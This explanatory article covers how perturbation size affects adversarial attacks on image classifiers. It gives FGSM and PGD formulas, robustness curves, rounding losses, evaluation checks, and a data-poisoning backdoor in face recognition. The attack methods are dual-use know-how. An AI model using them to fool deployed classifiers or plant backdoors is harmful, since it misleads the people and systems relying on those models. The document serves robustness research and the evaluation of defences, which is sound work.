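# How the size of a perturbation affects the success of adversarial attacks on neural networks

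## What is an adversarial attack, and how are its size and success measured?

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's data so that the model gives a wrong answer. In the most studied case, the model is a neural network that classifies images, and the change is a faint pattern added to a photograph. A person still recognises the object, but the network outputs a different label. The pattern is called the perturbation, written δ, and adding it to the original image x produces the adversarial example x + δ.

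By 2004, spammers were getting past learned filters by adding innocent words to their messages. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that for every deep network they studied and every image they tried, they could compute a perturbation that was hard to see and that changed the network's answer. Researchers had expected such tiny changes to be harmless, since they do not alter what the picture shows. The paper also tested random noise on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations computed to change the answer, with a standard deviation near 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters as well as its size, and to find a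 good direction an attacker needs to know how the network's output responds to each pixel.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

For each class a classifier computes a raw score, the logit, and its answer is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy loss condenses the result into one number, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class y:

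L(x, y) = −log p_y

In an invented example, a network with the classes cat, dog and fox gives a picture of a cat the logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. The margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, is 2. If a perturbation shifts the logits to 3, 2.5 and 1, the loss more than triples to 0.55, but the answer is still "cat" because the margin is positive. The label changes to "dog" only when the dog score exceeds the cat score, as with logits of 2.5, 3 and 1, where the loss is 1.05. Many attacks work on the loss, which changes smoothly, but their success depends on the sign of the margin.

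The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry for every number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

### How large is a perturbation?

Digital images usually hold each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a colour pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue. Two measures of perturbation size are in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change:

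‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The budget ε is the largest perturbation size an experiment allows. A common choice is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where the 255 comes from rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. This budget lets the attacker raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

The two norms permit different changes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 attacks on 16 models. For CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, it used budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.0 in ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so it has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which is over the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by 128/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.5, which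 is within the ℓ2 budget but 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. If every value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 length also grows with the number of values. The models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, took inputs of different sizes, so Dong and colleagues divided the ℓ2 length by the square root of the number of values.

A value such as "ε = 0.3" or "ε = 8" therefore can't be interpreted without its norm and scale. Neither norm matches what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say the same of every measure they use. The argument for keeping the norms is that they make the attacker's limits exact. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits represent real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will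 almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too.

### One step, or many

The simplest recipe for an attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Each value changes by the full budget ε, increasing where its gradient entry is positive and decreasing where it is negative. Over a short distance the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation raises it by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where the gᵢ are the gradient entries. If each δᵢ must stay between −ε and ε, this sum is largest when each δᵢ is ε times the sign of gᵢ, which is why the attack uses only the sign of the gradient.

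The same algebra explains how a change of a few levels can matter. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, such a perturbation moves the score by εmn. Its effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though its ℓ∞ size stays at ε. With random noise, the contributions from individual inputs mostly cancel.

Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels a gibbon after one FGSM step with ε = 0.007. In GoogLeNet's internal units, that is about one level of an 8-bit image. On MNIST they used a far larger budget, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack produced an error rate of 99.9% on a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, a more complex design. MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read the digits after a change this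 large.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with a series of small ones. The version in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, goes by the name of projected gradient descent (PGD), and the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends it as the starting point for ℓ∞ attacks:

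xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. (The method climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name is descent on the negative loss.)

A single step goes as follows, with the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues: a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, both on the scale from 0 to 255. First the attacker computes the gradient at the current image xₜ, which is usually no longer the original. Every value then moves 2 levels in the direction of its gradient sign. Projection pulls back any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original. Clipping, last, brings anything below 0 or above 255 back into the valid range. Four invented pixel values show the possible outcomes:

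| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the move | After projection | After clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 103 | positive | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 100 | 107 | positive | 109 | 108 | 108 |
| 3 | 1 | negative | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 200 | 196 | zero | 196 | 196 | 196 |

The second value has reached the limit set by the budget, and the third has reached black. The fourth does not change because its gradient is zero and the sign of zero is zero, so a larger budget would not change it either.

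Mądry and colleagues repeat the step 7 times during training and 20 times in their hardest CIFAR-10 test. Seven steps of 2 could change a pixel value by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget. They start from a random point inside the budget, while Kurakin and colleagues start from the original image. In an ℓ2 attack, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

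### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular label k. To make k more probable, the targeted attacker computes the loss for k instead of the true class and subtracts the step. Kurakin and colleagues found untargeted errors uninteresting on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because the network might only confuse two breeds of sled dog. They instead targeted the class that the network rated least likely. Any perturbation that achieves a targeted goal also achieves the untargeted one, but not vice versa, so success rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable. The choice of k also affects the success of targeted attacks, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest.

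The formulas for FGSM and PGD assume full access to the model (a "white-box" attack), because computing the gradient requires the weights. In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks the weights computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they control, and hopes that it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this work in part. Adversarial MNIST images made for one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% on another, while larger random noise caused no errors on that second network. Attacks that send many queries to the model and use its outputs fall between these two cases.

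All of these attacks alter an input to a trained model, whereas poisoning alters the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker adds about 50 doctored images to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000. The trained model behaves normally until someone presents the attacker's trigger pattern, such as a particular pair of reading glasses. It then identifies that person as whomever the attacker chose more than 90% of the time. The perturbation has to change what the model learns, unlike one applied at test time, which exploits a model whose training is over.

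### Four numbers that pass for "strength"

Papers and tutorials speak loosely of the strength, weight or magnitude of a perturbation, and they may mean any of four numbers.

| Quantity | What it sets | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget (ε) | The largest perturbation size the attacker may use | 8/255 in ℓ∞ |
| Step size (α) | How far one iteration moves | 2/255 |
| Penalty constant (c) | The weight on causing the error, relative to keeping the perturbation small | 0.01 to 100, the range Carlini and Wagner tried on MNIST |
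| Blend ratio | The share of an image that an overlaid pattern replaces | 0.2 |

A larger budget keeps every image the attacker could already choose and adds more. A larger step size changes how the search moves through the same set of images, which may make the search better or worse. The penalty constant is used in attacks that have no fixed budget and instead minimise a sum of perturbation size and failure to fool the model. Changing the constant shifts the trade-off between these two terms, and the perturbation size is a result of the minimisation. Changing the blend ratio changes the training data and so produces a different trained model. Evidence that success rises or falls with one of these four numbers therefore doesn't show how success changes with the other three.

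Papers use the same letters for different quantities. Carlini and Wagner multiply the term for causing the error by c, so a large c favours success, while Szegedy and colleagues had multiplied the perturbation size by c, so a large c favours small changes. The letter α is the step size in PGD, but in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) it is the blend ratio, and the area under the trigger pattern p becomes (1 − α)x + αp. A blend ratio does not measure perturbation size, because each value changes by α(p − x), which depends on the underlying picture. At a ratio of 0.2, a pattern value of 200 turns 100 into 120 but turns 190 into 192.

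Researchers sometimes change the budget and the step size together without mentioning it. FGSM takes one step of length ε, so its budget and step size are the same number, and raising ε raises both. In most of their experiments with the iterative method, Dong and colleagues set the step size α to 0.15ε, so a larger budget also meant longer steps. They also use "attack strength" for a different quantity, the number of iterations or queries.

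### Counting successes

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that get the result the attacker wants. In the definitions of Dong and colleagues, an untargeted attack counts only over the inputs that the model classified correctly to begin with:

success rate = (inputs right before the attack and wrong after it) / (inputs right before the attack)

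For targeted attacks, they measure success as the share of all inputs that receive the target label. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers do not require the original input to be classified correctly. For a backdoor, Chen and colleagues define success as the probability that an input carrying the trigger gets the attacker's label, and they check accuracy on ordinary inputs separately.

*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, tests an MNIST classifier that gets 9,873 of 10,000 test images right. After an FGSM attack with ε = 0.3, which is 76.5 levels out of 255, it gets 1,654 right. Its robust accuracy is 16.5%, and the attack's success rate is 83.2% (8,219 of the 9,873 images the classifier originally got right). Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives nearly the same figure, 83.5%, because the classifier made few mistakes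 before the attack.

The shortcut is misleading when the model is less accurate. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it more robust, then attacked it in several ways, each with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures, assuming that no attack corrected a wrong answer.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
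| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% | – |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 36% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 48% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% | 26% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% | 1% |

Subtracting from 100% would credit the 20-step attack with 54%, because it would count the mistakes that the network makes without any attack.

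The budget is the same in every row, but the success rate ranges from 1% to 48%, so a success rate depends on both the attack and the model. It can also understate the model's vulnerability. Carlini and Wagner observe that an attack can only put an upper bound on a network's robustness, since a better attack may always turn up, while a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. They count an image as a success only if it still fools the network after they round its pixel values to whole numbers, because some of their perturbations are small enough for rounding to matter.

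Some attacks set no budget and search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image. The success rate at a given ε is then the fraction of images whose perturbation is no larger than ε, and computing it for many values of ε gives a robustness curve. With either kind of attack, a failure at a given budget can occur because no adversarial example exists within it, because the search missed one, or because the experimenter made a mistake in the test.

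## Why do very small perturbations fail?

For every image that a classifier gets right, there is a distance below which no attack can work. Write r(x) for the size, under a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that turns the image x into a valid image with a wrong answer:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the predicted class of x + δ is wrong

If the budget ε is smaller than r(x), the attack fails however good the search is, because no image within the budget is an adversarial example. If ε is larger than r(x), an adversarial example exists within the budget, and an attack fails only if its search misses it. An image that the classifier already gets wrong has r(x) = 0.

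*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy, the height of the robustness curve, as the share of images whose r(x) exceeds ε. Nearly all published values of r(x) for deep networks are upper bounds because they come from attacks.

### The threshold of a linear classifier

A linear classifier is the exception, because its threshold has an exact formula. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is m(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each pixel value. Adding δ changes the margin by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ, so the attacker has to make this sum as negative as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best choice follows the signs, as in FGSM: each δᵢ is −ε times the sign of wᵢ. This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The image reaches the decision boundary when this total equals the margin:

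r∞(x) = m(x) / ‖w‖₁

Under an ℓ2 budget, the best direction is straight against w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no perturbation of length ε can lower the margin by more than ε‖w‖₂, which gives

r₂(x) = m(x) / ‖w‖₂

A perturbation slightly larger than this threshold crosses the decision boundary. The limits of the pixel range can raise the threshold a little, since a black pixel can't get darker. With more than two classes, the same ratio applies to each wrong class k, using the gap between the scores of k and the correct class and the difference between their weights. An untargeted attack only has to exceed the smallest of these ratios, while a targeted attack has to exceed the one for its chosen class.

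In an invented example, a linear classifier takes 3,072 pixel values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and an image has a margin of 3. Since ‖w‖₁ is 153.6, the ℓ∞ threshold is 3/153.6, or about 0.0195, just under 5/255. A budget of 4/255 can lower the margin by at most 2.41, to 0.59, so the answer stays correct. A budget of 5/255 can lower it by 3.01, which is enough to change the answer. Since ‖w‖₂ is about 2.77, the ℓ2 threshold is 3/2.77, or about 1.08.

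The formulas also show why high confidence alone is no protection. Multiplying all the weights and b by ten makes the margin ten times larger and the softmax probabilities more extreme, but the norm of the weights grows by the same factor, so the threshold does not change.

### Random noise of the same size

An attacker who doesn't know the weights might instead raise or lower each of the 3,072 values by 0.0195 at random. Each change would move the score by about 0.001, but most of the changes would cancel. The sum of n such random terms typically grows with √n instead of n, so the score would typically shift by only about 0.054. The attacker needs a shift of 3, which is about 55 (√3,072) times larger. For a typical shift to reach 3, the noise would have to change every value by about 1.08, which is more than the difference between black and white.

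Both perturbations have the same size in both norms. The only difference is that the attack uses the gradient to get all the signs right.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a more general version. Let the decision boundary near an image be flat and at distance r, and draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, with R at least r. The chance of crossing the boundary is then at most

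½ (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)

For 3,072 values, this comes to about 10⁻¹⁹² when the noise is twice as long as the smallest attack, and about one in ten million when it is ten times as long.

They also tested the idea on trained networks. For CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), they trained a separate small network for each pair of classes they studied. For every correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once, tried 256 lengths along that direction, up to an ℓ2 length of 5, and kept the shortest that changed the network's classification. They then added 2,000 random perturbations at each of several multiples of that length. For ImageNet, they used two ready-made networks with all 1,000 classes. The table gives results for images outside the training set. For the first three datasets, these are medians over several pairs of classes.

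| Dataset | Images open to the gradient attack | Noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns count only images on which the gradient attack succeeded. The counting favours noise, because one success in 2,000 tries is enough. For one picture of a cat, an attack of length 1.94 worked, but only 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations worked, even though they were ten times as long. For one picture of an aeroplane, only 4 of the 2,000 worked.

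Noise succeeded far more often, though, than the theorem allows for a flat boundary. When the noise was ten times as long as the estimated r(x), 2,000 tries per image should have succeeded on at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they succeeded on two in five. This is probably partly because real boundaries curve over such distances. The estimate, which uses a single gradient direction, may also be too high, in which case the noise was more than ten times the true threshold. The ImageNet results agree better with the theory, which predicts that noise becomes less effective as the number of pixel values grows. The ImageNet networks take 150,528 values per image.

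Training on noisy images didn't remove the weakness. Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes from automobiles, adding noise of up to 0.5 to each value in the training images. Test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.5%, and the gradient attack still worked on 74% of the images that the network got right.

### Thresholds of ordinary and robust networks

In a deep network, the effect of each pixel depends on the rest of the image, so there is no fixed w. Replacing w with the gradient of the margin gives an estimate of r(x) that is accurate only if the network is nearly linear between the image and the boundary. Scionis and colleagues use this kind of estimate to set the starting radius of one attack. The attack then shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure.

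Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, introduce an attack that starts from a distant image the network already assigns to another class, then follows the decision boundary towards the original image. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0006 (about 0.15 of one brightness level), this attack reduced accuracy to 37%, while PGD left it at 51%. So for at least 14% of the images, an adversarial example existed within the budget but PGD failed to find it.

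Training on adversarial examples, called adversarial training, produces much larger thresholds. Brendel and colleagues needed a budget of 0.03, or 7.65 levels, to reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 57%. That is 50 times the ImageNet budget. Not all of this difference can be attributed to training, because the ImageNet network also has about 49 times as many inputs, and having more inputs tends to lower an ℓ∞ threshold.

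The figures for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks aren't comparable with the adversarially trained network's median of 0.72. In the two-class networks of Sutton and colleagues, the shortest successful gradient attack had an average ℓ2 length of between 0.35 (cats against dogs) and 1.47 (automobiles against horses). Those attacks tried a single direction per image on an easy two-way choice, whereas the median of 0.72 comes from a much stronger search on ten classes.

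In 2026, Scionis and colleagues attacked 30 defended models with 1,000 images each. The best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of about 68% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the best ImageNet model had about 54% at 4/255. On both models, the attacks found no adversarial example within the budget for more than half of the images. Two older adversarially trained models had robust accuracies of about 51% and 32%. Robustness also depends heavily on the norm used in training. Two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist changes to a small number of pixels had a robust accuracy of 0% against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255.

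Thresholds also vary widely from image to image. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks at six budgets on networks adversarially trained at 8/255. The table shows the highest success rate of the four attacks, as a share of all test images, including those the network got wrong without any attack.

| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 33.2% | 62.9% |
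| 8/255 | 58.8% | 80.6% |
| 12/255 | 80.2% | 91.5% |
| 16/255 | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| 20/255 | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| 24/255 | 99.6% | 99.5% |

A budget of 4/255 is enough for an attack to succeed on a third of the CIFAR-10 images, but for about 7% of them, every attack failed even at 16/255. Whether a perturbation is too small therefore depends on the image and the network, and an average success rate doesn't show how much the required size varies.

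The perturbation size an attack needs also depends on its goal. When Brendel and colleagues required a particular wrong class instead of any wrong class, the median ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose from 0.13 to 0.40 on the ordinary ImageNet network and from 0.72 to 1.16 on the robust CIFAR-10 network.

### Losing the perturbation on the way

A perturbation can exceed r(x) and still fail because rounding can remove it before the image reaches the classifier. Attacks usually work with fractional pixel values, but common image files store only whole levels, and rounding to the nearest one erases any change of less than half a level. A perturbation of 0.15 of a level is enough to fool the ordinary ResNet-50 on many images, but it leaves a saved file identical to the original. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that tests that look for minimal perturbations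 produce some results within one level of the original, and that rounding these may make the prediction correct again.

Rounding can also undo larger perturbations if they stop just past the boundary. In the linear example, an image with a margin of 2.6 has a threshold of 4.32 levels. An attack that changes every value by 4.4 levels succeeds before rounding. Rounding reduces each change to 4 levels, which lowers the margin by only 2.41, so the answer is correct again. A change of 4.6 levels would have rounded to 5, and the attack would still have succeeded.

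In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 published attack and verification tools at their default settings. They computed each tool's success rate on the exact numbers, then converted the images back to whole pixel values and tested them again. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The FGSM figures below are for 10,000 MNIST images, and the others are for ImageNet.

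| Attack | Success on exact numbers | Success after rounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS, the method of Szegedy and colleagues | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest estimated boundary | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | 100% | 10% |

The attacks that try to make the perturbation as small as possible lost the most. The iterative method lost nothing because it moves in whole levels. FGSM lost almost nothing at its budget of 76.5 levels, and that small loss disappeared when Bu and colleagues set the budget to exactly 76 levels. They warn that comparisons between the tools may be unfair because the models and settings differ, but these differences don't affect the before-and-after comparison for each tool.

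Carlini and Wagner thought rounding had little effect. They noted that it rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, or 25.5 levels, and when it harmed their own attack, they could repair the image by changing one pixel value at a time. According to Bu and colleagues, that judgement was based on MNIST, where perturbations are large. The two findings can both hold if the effect of rounding depends on the size of the perturbation relative to one level. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) supports this explanation. Allowing attacks to output fractional values made almost no difference when the perturbations were large, but when they were small, rounding sometimes pushed the image back into its true class. An ℓ2 version of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both failed with rounding in cases where they succeeded without it.

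Images with whole-number pixel values are still vulnerable. An attacker can aim a little beyond the decision boundary, or choose which way to round each value. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to make that choice. Bu and colleagues searched directly among whole-number images and reached success rates close to 100% on both MNIST and ImageNet. Adversarial examples therefore exist among whole-number images, and the tools that lost them in rounding did so because they stopped too close to the boundary.

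JPEG compression adds coarser rounding. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and finely varying patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are usually largest for the finest patterns, so a faint, grainy perturbation can vanish even if it changed each pixel by a full level or more. Photographing an image can also damage a perturbation, because it adds blur, changes the lighting and alters the alignment of the pixels. Some perturbations survive this, as Kurakin and colleagues showed when a classifier still mislabeled printed adversarial images photographed with a phone.

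Sutton and colleagues argue that adding random noise to an adversarial image is very unlikely to restore the right answer, for the same geometric reason that noise rarely causes an error in the first place. Yet earlier experiments found that ordinary real-world changes to an image can disable an attack, so these changes don't act like random noise. An attacker whose image has to pass through a compressor or a lens therefore needs a perturbation that still exceeds r(x) after being weakened, and can't find out how much to add by testing with random noise.

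## Can success fall when the attacker is allowed a larger perturbation?

The best possible attack can't become less successful when its perturbation budget grows. A budget of 8/255 permits every change that a budget of 4/255 permits, so an attacker who has an adversarial example at 4/255 can reuse it at 8/255.

In symbols, let B(ε) be the set of perturbations no larger than ε that leave x + δ a valid image. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, then B(ε₁) lies inside B(ε₂), so the lowest margin m that an attacker can reach is at least as low in the larger set:

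min m(x + δ) over B(ε₂) ≤ min m(x + δ) over B(ε₁)

The same holds for the highest loss and for the best targeted attack. The argument works for any network, as long as the network, the image and the norm stay the same.

Counting over a test set gives the ideal robustness curve. With r(x) as the size of the smallest successful perturbation,

ρ*(ε) = (number of test images with r(x) > ε) / (number of test images)

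An image drops out of the count when ε reaches its r(x) and never returns, so ρ*(ε) never rises. The best attack's success rate, 1 − ρ*(ε)/ρ*(0), can therefore stay level but never fall. Suppose five images have thresholds of 0, 1, 3, 3 and 7 levels, where 0 means that the network is wrong without any attack. Then ρ*(ε) starts at 4/5, falls to 3/5 at one level, stays there at two, and drops to 1/5 at three and to 0 at seven. The success rate rises from 0% to 25%, 75% and finally 100%.

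A minimum-norm attack searches for r(x) directly and returns a distance d(x) that is at least as large. Scionis and colleagues use d(x) in place of r(x), so their measured curve lies on or above the ideal one. This curve can't rise either, because each image still has a single threshold. PGD and other attacks that take a budget as an input run again from scratch at every ε. They may miss at 8/255 an adversarial example they found at 4/255, so their measured success can fall as the budget grows.

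### A fixed size is not a cap

The nesting argument fails if the perturbation must have exactly a given size rather than at most that size. The perturbations of length exactly 3 include none of length 1.5, so an attacker who succeeds at length 1.5 may fail when required to use length 3.

Suppose an attacker moves away from an image along one direction, and the margin after a distance t is

m(t) = (1 − t)(2 − t)

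The network gives a wrong answer only when the margin is negative, which happens for t between 1 and 2.

| Distance t | Margin at t | A step of exactly t | A search over all steps up to t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | fails | fails |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | fails | succeeds |
| 3 | 2 | fails | succeeds |

A step of exactly 3 crosses the decision boundary twice and returns the margin to its starting value of 2. The search capped at 3 succeeds because it can stop at 1.5. Over many images, the success rate of the exact step falls whenever a larger step moves more images out of their band of wrong answers than into it.

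FGSM resembles the exact step because it moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget. Its success can fall as the budget grows, even when the code is correct, because it tries only one point and does not test any nearer to the image.

Enlarging the step can make an attack less successful against a trained network. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the training data, its accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose, while its accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell to zero. They then kept the FGSM direction for each test image and varied the length of the step. Accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length, or 1.6/255, and recovered as the step grew, so the full step was a weaker attack than a much shorter one in the same direction.

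A likely reason is that the network was trained only on full-length steps. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) proposes that such training may lower the loss for perturbations close to the maximum size while letting it rise for smaller ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calls it "decision boundary distortion" when a network resists the largest perturbation but not a smaller one. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli still consider the cause of the collapse an open question. They also produced a different kind of collapse by training on one-step DeepFool examples. In that case, longer steps were still more effective than shorter ones, but DeepFool calculates its own step length, and its steps became too short to work.

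The double crossing can also distort a robustness curve. For attacks that need a budget, Dong and colleagues run a binary search for the smallest ε that works on each image. This works only if an attack that fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one. If the search runs between 0 and 5 on the exact-step attack from the example, the first trial, at 2.5, fails. The search then tries only larger values and never finds the band between 1 and 2 where the attack succeeds. The image is counted as robust at every budget tested, and the mistake isn't visible in the resulting curve because the curve can't rise.

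### Checks on a measured curve

Since the best possible attack can't get worse as the cap grows, a measured fall in success means that the search missed adversarial examples within the larger cap. Carlini and colleagues made this one of their basic tests, on the grounds that an attack is probably flawed if its success ever decreases as the allowed distortion grows. In their checklist, they ask for success to increase "strictly", but nesting guarantees only that a perfect attack's success won't fall, and it can stay flat over some ranges of the cap.

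Carlini and colleagues also suggest extending the curve until success reaches 100%, as a check on the attack. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must assign all these grey images to the same class, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, including one that the network assigns to a different class. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should therefore always succeed. For such attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the perturbation, because the success rate is uninformative.

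Limits of this kind also exist in ℓ2. On MNIST, the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a defence can't credibly claim a median robustness beyond that.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applies these checks to AI-Guardian, a published defence. In the defence's original evaluation on MNIST, a version of PGD that tunes its own step size succeeded 20% of the time at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0. Even at 2.0, twice the full pixel range, no attack succeeded more than 30% of the time. A competent search could not produce either result. An attack designed for the defence later reached 92% targeted success at a budget of 0.25 and reduced the model's accuracy to 0%, which showed that the original success rates were low because the attacks were weak.

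A curve that shows success rising with perturbation size can be just as misleading. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) propose a defence that passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, before it reaches an ImageNet classifier. They tested it with PGD attacks that did not account for the filters and with attacks that averaged the gradient over several random draws of the filter at each step. The table gives robust accuracy for the same type of classifier, a vision transformer.

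| ℓ∞ budget | PGD that ignores the filters | PGD averaging 5 draws | PGD averaging 20 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 76.1% | 74.6% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 68.3% | 37.5% | 18.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily in every column, yet at 8/255 the results from the attack that ignores the filters overstate robustness by at least 49 percentage points. Guesmi and Shafique present these results only as an upper bound. They ran this attack at sizes up to 20/255, where accuracy was still 58.6%. Continuing to 128/255, which is large enough to turn any image grey, would have tested the attack more strictly.

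The first check should also allow for some randomness. With five draws and a budget of 1/255, accuracy was 82.0%, slightly higher than the 80.5% reported without an attack. The defence may choose a different filter each time, so chance could explain this small reversal, but not AI-Guardian's results at twice the pixel range.

### Curves that cross

Nesting constrains each network's curve separately, so one network can be more robust than another at small budgets and less robust at large ones. Dong and colleagues found such a case in 2019, when they compared the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. TRADES was more accurate under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. The curves must cross at least twice, because TRADES is also less accurate on unaltered images, at 84.9% against 87.3%.

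In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues measured how much such crossings affect rankings by ranking 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten budgets. They used AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places over the range of budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

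Ranks can exaggerate the differences, though. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, six of the CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a model could move five places by gaining about three percentage points.

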